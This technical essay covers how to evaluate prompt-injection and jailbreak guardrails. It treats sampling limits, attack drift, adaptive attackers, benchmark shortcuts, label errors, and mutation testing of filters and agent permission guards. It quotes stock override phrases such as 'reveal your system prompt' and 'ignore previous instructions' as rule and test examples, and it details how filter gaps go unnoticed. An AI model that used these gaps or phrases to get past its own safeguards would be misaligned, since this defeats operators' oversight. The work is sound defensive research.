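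A different problem with machine-generated attacks is that a sample of them measures only how the filter performs against the generator that produced them. *STADS* (2018) applies the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. In one test, 447 paths through the program had appeared exactly once after 63.6 million inputs, so about seven in a million further inputs would take a new path. This estimate holds only for inputs the tool can generate. The paper compares this limit to an ecologist's net, which may fail to trap species smaller than its mesh. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the same formula estimates what users will encounter only if the sample comes from users.

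The error from sampling the wrong distribution can be large. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of hand-written rules that block dangerous actions by AI agents. The rules missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a collection that developers had used to patch the rules. They missed 52.9% in an outside collection that covered areas such as cloud credentials and databases, although nobody had designed those actions to get past the rules. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found the same weakness in trained detectors by testing them on datasets withheld from training.

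The safest source is the operator's own traffic, but in the earlier example it contained 100 attacks per million inputs. An operator would have to label about three million inputs correctly to get 300 randomly drawn attacks.

### A distribution that drifts

Even a perfect sample of attacks goes out of date. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched several editions of Common Crawl for known injection patterns, using its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove harmless matches. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A filter's recall depends on the mix of attacks rather than their number, and Google's search could easily miss a change in the mix because it wouldn't find attacks that use new wording.

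Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages on which they had found injections. Among pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection, and the rest had acquired one since. When the team revisited injections in the visible structure of pages in January 2026, about a third had disappeared within three months. These are signs of steady turnover, though a new page may repeat an old template.

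For jailbreaks, there is more direct evidence that drift damages a detector. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a classifier trained on one month of data and then left fixed eventually becomes ineffective as attacks evolve. Continual retraining worked better, but it relies on new jailbreaks having something in common with earlier ones. The researchers therefore added a separate monitor for radically new attacks, though it was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar ones.

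A tester who relies on an old test result has to assume something about how much the attacks have changed since. Suppose the test showed a miss rate of at most 1%, and a tenth of attacks have since been replaced by new kinds while the rest follow the old distribution. In the worst case, the filter misses all the new attacks, and its miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. The tester cannot tell from the old sample whether the replaced share is a tenth or a half.

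Using only recent attacks reduces the problem but makes the sample smaller. At 100 attacks a month, three months without a miss would give a limit of 1%, but some of the evidence would be three months old. One month without a miss would give a weaker limit of 3%. If the tester knows how the mix has changed, Li and colleagues' method can correct for the change. But no correction can show how a filter handles a kind of attack that was never in the sample.

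### An attacker who responds to the guardrail

Drift can happen whichever guardrail an operator installs, but an adaptive attacker chooses inputs after learning how the guardrail behaves, so changing the guardrail also changes the attacks. This makes even a perfect record of past attacks misleading. Suppose an operator uses last month's attacks to compare the current filter with a possible replacement. Some of the attackers had already learned how to get past the current filter, but none had seen the replacement, so the comparison is biased in the replacement's favour.

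The miss rate is an average that weights each possible attack by how often it arrives. This is a sensible measure when those frequencies do not depend on the filter, but an adaptive attacker will send only the attacks that get through. A filter that misses one attack in a million under some fixed distribution would almost certainly pass a test on 300 random attacks, or on 3,000. But an attacker who finds an attack it misses can send that attack repeatedly, and the filter's miss rate for that attacker is then 100%.

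A filter's security against such an attacker depends on the worst input the attacker can find within a budget of time, money, attempts and knowledge of the filter. The input must get past the filter and still make the model do what the attacker wants. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, the attacker either finds an input that works or does not. A tester can therefore ask how large a budget the search requires, or how likely an attacker with a given budget is to succeed.

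As in the earlier example of a 100-attempt campaign, repeated attempts are dangerous even if the attacker has no skill. An attacker who learns from the verdicts should usually need fewer attempts.

Statistics can still help if the tester counts whole campaigns instead of single attacks. If ten independent teams with the same budget all fail to beat a guardrail, the tester can be 95% confident that a similar team would succeed less than 26% of the time. A more skilled or better-funded team might do much better.

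Kaur adds that a team's failure is informative only if the team would probably have beaten a weaker system. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe system and a 10% chance against a safe one. If it fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. If the chance against a safe system were 85%, the odds would rise only 1.5-fold. A team's success rate against weak systems is therefore not enough to show how strongly its failures indicate that a system is safe.

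### Whether static tests mislead

In a static test, the tester chooses all the attacks in advance. Fomin and Yang both note that adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and some researchers conclude that static tests overstate how robust a defence is. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and only needs to steal the data once.

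Willison's argument is convincing for attackers who can retry easily and do serious damage with one success, but much less so for someone who posts a single text on a website and never learns what happened to it. If a thousand such people each tried once, a filter that catches 99% of attacks would stop about 990 of them.

Fomin regards static tests on unfamiliar data and tests by adaptive attackers as complementary. Static tests are easy to repeat, and a bad result proves that a filter is also weak against adaptive attackers, because they can use the same attacks. If a filter misses half of a public collection, there is no need to hire a skilled team to test it further for weakness. A good result proves much less, because an adaptive attacker may find an attack outside the collection.

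Many real attackers also appear not to adapt. Khodayari and colleagues found mostly fixed strings, which they think partly explains why models seldom followed the instructions in them. Google found mainly experiments and pranks by individual website authors, and few signs of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

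This evidence probably understates how many attackers adapt. Searches of public pages for known wordings are most likely to find people who reuse those wordings. They would miss an attacker who had tailored an email to one company's filter. Google also expects attacks to become more sophisticated as AI makes them cheaper to carry out and AI systems become more valuable targets.

A small minority of adaptive attackers could account for most of a filter's misses. Suppose a filter misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 90% of adaptive ones, and one attack in 20 is adaptive. Its overall miss rate is about 5.5%, and more than four in five of the missed attacks are adaptive. A static test of ordinary attacks would measure only the 1% miss rate. If the adaptive attackers also choose the most valuable targets, their share of the harm would be larger than their share of the misses.

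## What labelled benchmarks can stand in for

A labelled benchmark is a collection of texts, each with a verdict such as "attack" or "harmless". In software-testing terms, it is a human oracle applied to a convenience sample, because people supply the verdicts and the texts are ones that were easy to collect. Developers often quote a guardrail's benchmark score as if it were an estimate of performance in service. That is valid only if the texts resemble the operator's traffic and the verdicts match the ones the operator would want.

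### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Developers commonly merge several public datasets, train a detector on most of the items and test it on the rest. In February 2026, Fomin measured how much this procedure overstates a detector's performance. Fomin's collection had 18 datasets and 105,000 items, including jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool responses, attempts to extract passwords, plain harmful requests and harmless text. The detectors were simple classifiers that took as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

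Fomin compared two kinds of test. Cross-validation shuffles the items from all the datasets together and splits them into five parts. Each part in turn tests a classifier trained on the other four, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a classifier on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one.

The measure was AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless item. It was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on withheld datasets, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of the drop in AUC could come from pooling scores from many separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ. But accuracy also fell by 1 to 25 percentage points on each of the six datasets that had an official test set.

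A detector can do well under cross-validation by learning the style of each dataset. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, of which six contained only attacks and five only harmless text. In the merged dataset of attempts to extract a password, every item began with the same instruction to protect the password LIGHTHOUSE. A classifier could label all 10,114 items correctly by flagging this instruction, without learning anything about extraction. Accuracy on this kind of item was 99.5% when the training data included the dataset and 79.4% when the dataset was left out.

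The datasets were easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each item came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations behind the AUC figures, and 96.6% of the time using sparse features, a re-encoding of the activations that is meant to be easier to interpret. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

This does not prove that the detectors relied on style. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, AUC barely changed, and the paper does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. The gap was also 12.5 points on datasets that mix attacks with harmless text, where recognising the dataset is not enough to tell the two apart. Some withheld datasets may contain unfamiliar attacks. When Fomin withheld both datasets of plain harmful requests instead of one at a time, accuracy on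 them fell from 71% to 45%, so training on one had helped the detector with the other. Whatever the cause, cross-validation overstated how well the detectors handled a new dataset, even without attackers who adapt to them.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found a shortcut in MSSBench, an image benchmark that tests whether models can tell when a photograph makes an ordinary request dangerous. In its chat portion, the unsafe photographs tended to be larger. Classifying an image as unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels gave the right answer in 82.3% of 1,200 cases. This rule tied or beat six of the seven commercial models they tested, without using the image's content. On a corrected subset, it did no better than chance.

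Barrios and Barrios found no comparable size cue in five other sets of cases, so such leaks are not universal. But they are easy to look for. For example, someone testing an injection filter could check how well text length or formatting alone predicts the labels.

### Familiar items and different tasks

A detector may also have seen the test items during training. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on one that was new to it. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and equals 1 only if both are perfect.) The paper presents this drop as evidence of memorisation.

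Another plausible explanation for the zero on the second test set, JBB-Behaviors, is that ProtectAI's detector uses a different definition of an attack. If so, the zero is little evidence of memorisation. JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful. The detector looks for injections, and a request for dangerous information need not contain one. In Fomin's tests, the same detector caught none of the plain harmful requests but 74% of the jailbreaks.

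New test items can also be harder than old ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the guardrail that did best on 1,300 public prompts classified 91.0% of those correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones put their requests in a professional context. The 57-point drop combines the effects of novelty and disguise, which this comparison cannot separate.

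### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A convenience sample of harmless text can be just as misleading. Most ordinary questions look nothing like an injection, so a detector can have a low false-positive rate on them and still block people who write about security. Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench (published in September 2026) partly to measure this. It has 3,918 ordinary test items and 1,472 harmless texts about subjects such as system prompts and security. They took 872 of the harmless texts from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 themselves.

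Two detectors, adapted from the pretrained language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT, had F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.983 on the ordinary test data. The DeBERTa detector blocked 31% of the external security-related texts, but only 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts. The DistilBERT detector blocked 46% of the external texts.

Detection depended on a text's form as well as its subject. The DeBERTa detector blocked 59% of external texts that contained constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 25% of those that did not. A third, simpler detector, which counted words and word pairs, gave an attack probability of 0.72 to a question about why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase in legal software.

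Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds on the three detectors, and no threshold kept any detector's F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking at most 10% of the external texts. With F1 held at 0.95, the DeBERTa detector still blocked an average of 23% of them. In one of its training runs, about a third of the harmless security-related texts scored above 0.9, so these were not borderline cases.

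They then added 419 harmless texts, written in the same way as their own 600 test texts, to the training data and retrained both detectors.

| | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on ordinary test data | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Share of their own harmless texts blocked | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Share of external harmless texts blocked | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

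A developer who tested only on the first kind of security-related text would have concluded the problem was almost gone. On the external texts, the DeBERTa detector hardly improved, and DistilBERT's improvement was too inconsistent across training runs to be statistically significant. Using between 100 and 419 extra texts made no systematic difference. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on texts like the external ones would help.

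They warn that these are stress rates, not deployment rates. They chose the external texts for their subject matter, so a detector that blocks 31% of them will not block 31% of an operator's harmless traffic. Suppose the DeBERTa detector blocked security-related text and other harmless text at exactly the rates measured here. Its overall rate would then depend on how much of the operator's harmless traffic was security-related, which the benchmark cannot measure. If the share were 1%, the detector would block about 1.5% of harmless traffic, and if it were 20%, about 7%.

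F1 has a similar problem because it depends on precision, which varies with prevalence. About half of the ordinary test items were injections. Shire and Kim calculate that the DeBERTa detector's precision would be 7% if only one input in 1,000 were an injection. Its F1 would then be about 0.13 instead of 0.988.

### Confident misses when the attacks change

Developers also use benchmarks to choose a threshold that may not suit other kinds of text. In Biswas's tests, published in June 2026, detectors with thresholds set on standalone harmless prompts missed from 1% to 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. The missed attacks scored so low that an operator could not have told from their scores that the miss rate had risen.

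Calibration is a standard check on a detector's scores. If a detector is well calibrated, about one in ten of the inputs it scores at 10% are attacks, for example. To calculate the calibration error, a tester groups inputs with similar scores, measures the gap in each group between the average score and the actual share of attacks, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Biswas calculated this error for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 on documents with scams or misinformation inserted. It was 0.062 across all inputs but 0.907 across attacks alone. The test set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that scored every input zero would have an error of 60 ÷ 838, or 0.072. A nearly useless detector could therefore have an error of 0.062.

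The error of 0.907 on attacks shows that they got low scores, but a detector can still catch low-scoring attacks if its threshold is low enough. At its threshold of 0.004, Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of these attacks. A large error on attacks alone also doesn't show that a detector is poorly calibrated overall. A detector that gave every input a score of 7.2%, the true share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated across all inputs, yet its error on attacks alone would be 0.928.

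For the operator, it matters more whether a different threshold would help. Biswas also prompted a language model to act as a judge, and it missed 80.5% of one group of attacks, which were instructions inside documents, such as to answer in emoji. But its AUROC on this group was 0.909, so it usually scored the attacks above the harmless documents, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them. An operator could choose that threshold from a sample of harmless documents, without collecting any attacks.

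ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same group, worse than guessing. When Biswas reset its threshold to allow 1% false positives on the harmless documents, the detector missed 99% of the attacks. Another experiment suggests why standalone prompts are a poor substitute for documents. The detector gave a set of instructions an average score of 0.60 inside 600 characters of neutral padding, but 0.007 inside the same length of coherent, harmless text.

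### Errors in the labels

Even with a perfect sample, wrong labels would make a benchmark less reliable. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guardrail from Astroware AI, includes an audit of 1,420 cases in which the guardrail's verdict differed from a benchmark's label. The developers judged that the label was wrong in 731 cases (51%) and that their guardrail was wrong in 648. They considered the other 41 ambiguous. The guardrail looks for harmful requests from users, so the audit is indirect evidence about injection benchmarks.

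Nearly all the label errors marked harmless prompts as harmful. The developers attributed 77% of the apparent misses to wrong labels, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Prompts labelled harmful included requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

Some of the audit's examples of mislabelling are convincing, and *HaloGuard 1.0* reports the original figures beside the corrected ones. But the developers judged the labels against the same written policy they had used to generate their training data. That policy treats a Spanish-language question about how to "stalk" Facebook photos as safe, because looking at public photos is legal. Another operator might reasonably want to block it. The audit therefore counts disagreements with one company's policy as mislabels, and a guardrail trained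 on that policy is likely to score well on the corrected labels.

The audit also examined only failures, which biases the correction. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless, and a guardrail has the same original error rates as the smaller model.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail allows |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 905, not reviewed | 95, reviewed |
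| Labelled harmless | 43, reviewed | 957, not reviewed |

If reviewers decide that 66 of the 95 apparent misses were harmless, 29 misses remain among 934 harmful prompts, so the miss rate is 3.1%. But if 2% of the 957 unreviewed prompts in the bottom row are harmful, the guardrail missed those 19 too, and its miss rate is 5.0%. Reviewing only the failures cannot find these 19, because the guardrail and the label both wrongly classed them as harmless.

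Such a review can also miss false alarms. If benchmarks often label harmless prompts as harmful, some of the 905 blocked prompts are probably harmless too. If 5% of them are, the guardrail has 45 more false alarms, and its false-positive rate is 7.9% instead of 4.0%. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures conservative because failures the developers did not review still count as failures. That is true of the disagreements, but the true error rates could be higher if the unreviewed agreements contain errors.

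Medical researchers face the same choice when a new test disagrees with an established one. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* followed up 62 disputed results, and the test's measured agreement on positive samples rose to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also re-examined disputed results, but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's accuracy.

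A less biased audit samples items regardless of the guardrail's verdict. Shire and Kim did this for 200 of their security-related harmless texts. A second annotator, who could not see the original labels or any detector's verdict, agreed with the first in 199 cases on whether the text was harmless. Both annotators belonged to the project, but their agreement is still good evidence that label errors do not explain the high false-positive rates. They agreed on whether a text was closely related to security only 75.5% of the time.

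Careful checking cannot resolve disputes about what counts as an attack. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes many of its guardrail's apparent errors to doubtful labels. It also reports that the guardrail flags prompts that begin with "ignore all previous instructions" even when the rest is harmless. This is a false alarm on a benchmark of harmful content, but it could be a correct detection for an injection filter.

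Biswas faced a similar decision with BIPIA, a public benchmark of instructions hidden in emails and other documents. Many of its "attacks" were ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book, and Biswas excluded them because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. But an email that tells the assistant to recommend a book is an attack under the authority-based definitions of injection if the user asked only for a summary, even though it does little harm. Including or excluding such items changes the miss rate even if the detector stays the same.

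### What a score does establish

A benchmark score measures how one configuration of a guardrail performs on the benchmark's sample, judged by its labels. Changing the configuration can change the score a lot. Fomin gave the same language model four prompts for judging whether a text was an attack, and it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the prompt. With the prompt that gave the 93% rate, the model also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

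Within these limits, a benchmark score is useful. If an update makes a filter miss 50 attacks it used to catch, the developer knows something has become worse and can investigate those 50 examples without knowing the threat distribution.

But a benchmark may not even show which of two filters is better for a given operator. On the ordinary test data in PIDS-Bench, the DistilBERT detector had a higher F1 than the word-counting detector, 0.983 against 0.966. On attacks that used programming vocabulary, the DistilBERT detector caught 44% and the word-counting detector caught 92%. The word-counting detector also blocked harmless code less often, so it would have been the better choice for a software company despite its lower F1.

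## Mutation testing: putting faults into the guardrail to test its tests

Developers rerun a guardrail's tests after every update, but this is useful only if the tests fail when something breaks. Mutation testing measures whether they do. A tester makes copies of the guardrail, or of the system around it, puts one fault into each, and runs the tests on all of them. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if its result on the mutant differs from its result on the original. A mutant survives if no test kills it.

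Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, survive because they behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. *Lecture 2*, from a course on software testing, gives the example of a function that finds the smaller of two numbers by returning a if a < b and b otherwise. Changing a < b to a ≤ b affects which variable the function returns only when a and b are equal, so the result is always the same.

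The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill, so the tester has to decide which survivors are equivalent before calculating it. People do this by hand because no algorithm can settle every case, according to *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018).

Mutation testing can work without a ground-truth oracle, because the tester only needs to know whether a mutant's result differs from the original guardrail's. The original is the standard even where it is wrong, so a mutant that blocks an attack the original allows still counts as killed.

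Security researchers also use "mutation" to mean altering attack texts, for example by swapping words or inserting invisible characters. This tests the guardrail, which fails if an altered attack gets through. Mutation testing alters the guardrail rather than the texts, so an altered guardrail that passes every test indicates a gap in the tests. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, make the same distinction between changing a model's input and changing the system around it.

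### Ten mutants of an injection filter

Suppose an injection filter normalises each text by removing invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters. It then applies hand-written rules and runs a classifier that scores the text between 0 and 1. It blocks the text if a rule matches, the score is at least 0.5, or the classifier returns no score within two seconds. The filter checks both user messages and tool outputs. Its tests send texts directly to the filter and check the verdicts.

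| Deliberate fault | Test that exposes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the normalisation step | Attack with invisible characters between the letters | Killed |
| Drop the rule against "reveal your system prompt" | Attack that contains this phrase but scores only 0.3 | Killed |
| Raise the threshold to 0.9 | Attack that matches no rule and scores 0.7 | Killed |
| Lower the threshold to 0.1 | Harmless newsletter that scores 0.2 | Killed |
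| Skip tool outputs | Attack inside a web page | Killed |
| Remove the filter altogether | Any attack that the filter blocks | Killed |
| Allow the text if the classifier times out | None in the suite | Survives |
| Drop the rule against encoded text | None in the suite | Survives |
| Read only the first 1,000 characters | None in the suite | Survives |
| Drop the rule against "ignore previous instructions" | None possible, because another rule blocks any text containing "previous instructions" | Equivalent |

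The tests kill six of the nine non-equivalent mutants, so the mutation score is 6/9, or 67%. If the tester failed to recognise the equivalent mutant, the score would be 6/10. If the tester recognised it but wrongly dismissed the timeout mutant as equivalent too, the score would be 6/8.

The surviving mutants are more useful to the developer than the score, because each one points to a missing test. The timeout mutant, for instance, shows that the suite needs a test in which the classifier is too slow to answer. Writing three such tests would raise the score to 100%, but the filter's recall and protective value would not change unless one of the new tests failed on the original filter and led to a repair.

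A mutant can be better than the original. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets more attacks through but reduces false alarms, which could increase the filter's protective value if attacks are rare and the model resists most of them. Mutation testing treats the higher threshold as a fault only because the developer chose a different one.

### Expected results that move with the fault

A mutant can also survive when a test calculates the expected result from the code it is testing. Canedo found this problem in tests of an air traffic control simulator (*Oracles That Cannot Fail*, 2026). Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped holding pattern, whose width is twice their turning radius. One mutant changed a speed in the simulator from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% narrower. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it still passed. It had calculated the expected width with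 the simulator's own turning-radius function, at the same wrong speed, so the expected width shrank too.

Canedo replaced this expected value with one based on published flight procedures and left the simulator unchanged. The tests then killed 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program. In another part, Canedo made the opposite change to a sound test, which then killed 4 fewer of 19 mutants. Canedo predicted both effects before measuring them. The evidence comes from one program and one author, but the mechanism is not specific to aircraft.

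Tests of an injection filter can have the same flaw. Suppose a test reads the threshold from the filter's settings and requires the filter to block a text only if its score reaches that threshold. When a mutant raises the threshold to 0.9, the test no longer requires the filter to block an attack that scores 0.7, so it passes even though the mutant allows the attack. A test that required the filter to block this attack whatever the threshold would kill the mutant.

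This mistake is especially tempting when nobody has the correct verdicts, because running the filter is the easiest way to get expected ones. A developer can avoid it by saving the verdicts of an earlier version and never recalculating them during the test. The saved verdicts may be wrong, but they stay the same when a fault is put into the filter.

Canedo's broader results show that a large set of tests may add little. The simulator had 12 test suites that checked general properties, such as whether an aircraft goes through the stages of its approach in order. Out of 366 mutants, these suites killed only three that the older hand-written tests had missed. Canedo attributes this partly to expected values taken from the code under test. Mutation testing revealed the weakness, which the developer could not have learned from seeing all the tests pass.

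### Removing the whole filter

The tests in the worked example cover only the filter. A developer could instead test the whole assistant end to end by sending it attacks and checking whether it does what the attacker wants. The mutant with no filter may survive these tests, because if the model refuses every attack unaided, the tests pass with or without the filter.

In that case, every other mutant that only makes the filter more permissive also survives, assuming the model behaves the same way each time. Such a mutant either blocks an attack or passes it to a model that will refuse it. The tests could kill only one of the nine non-equivalent mutants in the example, the one with the lower threshold, because it would block the newsletter and leave a user's task unfinished. With the same texts and filter, the mutation score would be 1/9 instead of 6/9.

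The developer could raise the score by testing the filter's verdicts directly or by finding attacks that the model obeys. But the removal mutant's survival also helps the developer judge the filter's protective value (the harm it prevents minus the harm of its false alarms), because it shows that the filter prevented no harm on those attacks with that model. This mutant would also have survived in the coding environment where Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts without safeguards. A different set of attacks, or a different model behind the same filter, could give the opposite result.

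If an end-to-end test kills the removal mutant because an attack succeeds without the filter, the filter has prevented at least one successful attack. The share of the suite's attacks that succeed only without the filter estimates the filter's benefit on those attacks. The mutation score doesn't reflect this share, because the mutant counts as killed whether there is one such attack or a hundred.

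*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes recording two kinds of kill when other safety mechanisms may keep a fault from affecting safety. A test weakly kills a mutant if the fault changes the car's control signals but does not affect safety. It strongly kills the mutant if the fault makes the car violate a safety rule. For a guardrail, a changed verdict would be a weak kill, and an attack that succeeds as a result would be a strong one.

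Shin also suggests treating a mutant as equivalent if no test in the suite kills it even weakly. In the worked example, this would exclude all three survivors and raise the score from 6/9 to 6/6. The suite would get a perfect score because it lacked the tests that would expose those faults.

### Trained classifiers and random outputs

A trained classifier has few lines of code that a tester can usefully delete, so the tester can instead damage its training data, for example by reversing 5% of the labels or leaving out every injection that arrived in a tool output. Shin notes that researchers also alter a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or remove some of its artificial neurons. Changing the weights directly is quicker because it requires no retraining, but the change is harder to relate to a mistake a developer might make.

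Other mutants change the training procedure. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of neural network fault, most of them taken from a mutation tool called DeepCrime. The 16 include a wrong learning rate, a missing layer, and a wrong loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). DeepCrime's designers based its mutations on a catalogue of real faults.

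Kim and colleagues also point out that retraining a network can give different results even if nothing has changed. A text that scores 0.51 in one training run may score 0.48 in the next. If one changed verdict counted as a kill, a tester could kill a classifier with no inserted fault just by retraining it.

The tester can deal with this by training both versions several times and comparing the results statistically. Suppose the tester trains the original classifier and the mutant five times each, and measures recall on the same attacks after each run. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, so if the fault made no difference, the chance that the mutant would get the five lowest results is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. With only three runs of each, the chance would be 1 in 20.

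A rule for counting a mutant as killed should also require a minimum difference, because with enough runs, even a drop in recall from 90.0% to 89.8% can be statistically significant. A tester who examines 100 mutants at a 5% significance level should still expect about five false kills if none of the faults has an effect.

Language models used as judges produce random outputs without any retraining. A common remedy is to run each test several times and take a majority vote. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict on each text 90% of the time. The chance that at least two out of three runs give the unusual verdict is

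3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

A single test whose result changes by chance is enough to kill a mutant. With 50 independent tests, an exact copy of the judge would have a 76% chance of appearing faulty. Nine runs per test would reduce this to about 4%. A tester can check for the problem by including an unmodified copy of the judge among the mutants and counting how often the tests kill it.

Voting can also hide real faults. If a fault makes an assistant leak a password in 30% of runs, the leak will appear in a majority of three runs only about 22% of the time. For an event that should never happen, it is better to count a single occurrence as a kill.

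### Mutants of agents and their permissions

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran a large experiment on teams of AI agents. One of their ten systems is an airline assistant in which one agent sorts customers' requests, another answers common questions and a third changes seats. Each agent has a list of permitted tools and a list of forbidden ones. A guard outside the model blocks calls to forbidden tools, so it is a guardrail on actions. For example, it prevents the agent that answers questions from changing a seat.

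They defined 14 types of fault, such as removing a hand-off between agents, swapping one tool for another, moving a forbidden tool to the permitted list or deleting an agent's instructions. They tested 1,084 mutants in 29,601 agent runs, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and decided each kill by a majority vote of three runs.

A test could kill a mutant under any of three rules, each scored separately. Under the coordination rule, a mutant was killed if its run differed from the original system's in the tools used, blocked calls or hand-offs. Under the outcome rule, the difference had to be in the order of steps or in whether the agent completed the task. Under the safety rule, the mutant had to make a tool call that the original system forbade.

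| Test suite | Coordination rule | Safety rule | Removed restrictions, outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style: agents within two hand-offs of the start | 0.717 | 0.559 | 0.280 |
| End-to-end: one or two tests per agent | 0.560 | 0.503 | 0.200 |
| Random: a tenth of all tests | 0.488 | 0.401 | 0.190 |
| Full: a test for every agent, permission, restriction and hand-off | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

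The safety rule is the most relevant to guardrails. The full suite exposed 177 mutants that made forbidden calls, and the best of the smaller suites missed 78 of them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say this is because ordinary tests rarely include requests for something forbidden. The agent that answers questions can still do its job well after gaining permission to change seats. To find the fault reliably, a tester has to ask that agent to change a seat and check that the guard stops it.

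The full suite's scores are perfect by definition, because the study counted a mutant as killable only if a test in that suite exposed it. The smaller suites' scores are therefore relative to the full suite. Scores also depend on the number of tests, so part of the gap between the suites may reflect their size. The full suite had 403 tests and the random suite only about 40, yet the random suite killed nearly half the mutants under the coordination rule.

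Mutants that removed a restriction had the lowest scores, 0.19 to 0.28. By Kahani and Bagherzadeh's definition, this mutant removes the restriction on a tool without adding the tool to the permitted list, so the agent still cannot use it. They sometimes describe it, however, as giving the agent a new capability. None of the 126 such mutants made a successful forbidden call. The low scores therefore concern changes in the agent's steps or in whether it completed its task, not the rate at which tests detect security breaches.

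Removing a restriction could still become dangerous if a second fault later made the tool available. Kahani and Bagherzadeh put only one fault into each mutant, so they did not test such combinations. Stacked guardrails have the same problem. If two filters each block every attack in an end-to-end test suite, a mutant that lacks one of them will survive, even though the system has lost its backup.

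#### A small test of safety mechanisms

In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) used a much smaller set of mutants. Their software sits between an AI agent and the outside services it calls. It removes data that a service may not see, rejects unauthorised actions and avoids repeating an action when it is unclear whether the first attempt worked. They disabled five mechanisms one at a time and ran 43 tests on each version.

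| Disabled mechanism | Tests that failed |
|---|---|
| Removal of data the service may not see | 2 |
| Checks on which services are eligible | 15 |
| Rejection of unauthorised actions | 4 |
| Protection against repeating uncertain actions | 3 |
| Memory of completed actions | 2 |

The tests killed all five mutants, but only two tests detected the loss of the mechanism that limits disclosure. If someone deleted or weakened both, this fault would go unnoticed.

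The tests caught all five mutants, but this is weak evidence that they would catch other faults. Even if the mutants had been a random sample of possible faults, the tests could miss up to 45% of such faults at 95% confidence. Waghmare and Sufi instead chose the mutants themselves, and they say that this small set cannot establish that the tests are adequate. The experiment used scripted requests with no language model or injection attacks, so it is evidence only about the tests of the surrounding software.

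Waghmare and Sufi also found a check that could pass without testing anything. Their software approves a replacement service if every test case gives the expected result. It accepted a record with no test cases because that condition is automatically true when there are none.

#### Faults written in plain language

An agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, but deleting a random word from the prompt may not affect that behaviour. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) uses semantic mutation, which starts each mutant from a description of a failure, such as "skip authorisation checks". A language model rewrites the agent's prompt to produce that failure while keeping the prompt plausible. A separate trial then checks that the agent's behaviour has changed. If five attempts fail to produce the change, Rehan excludes the mutant.

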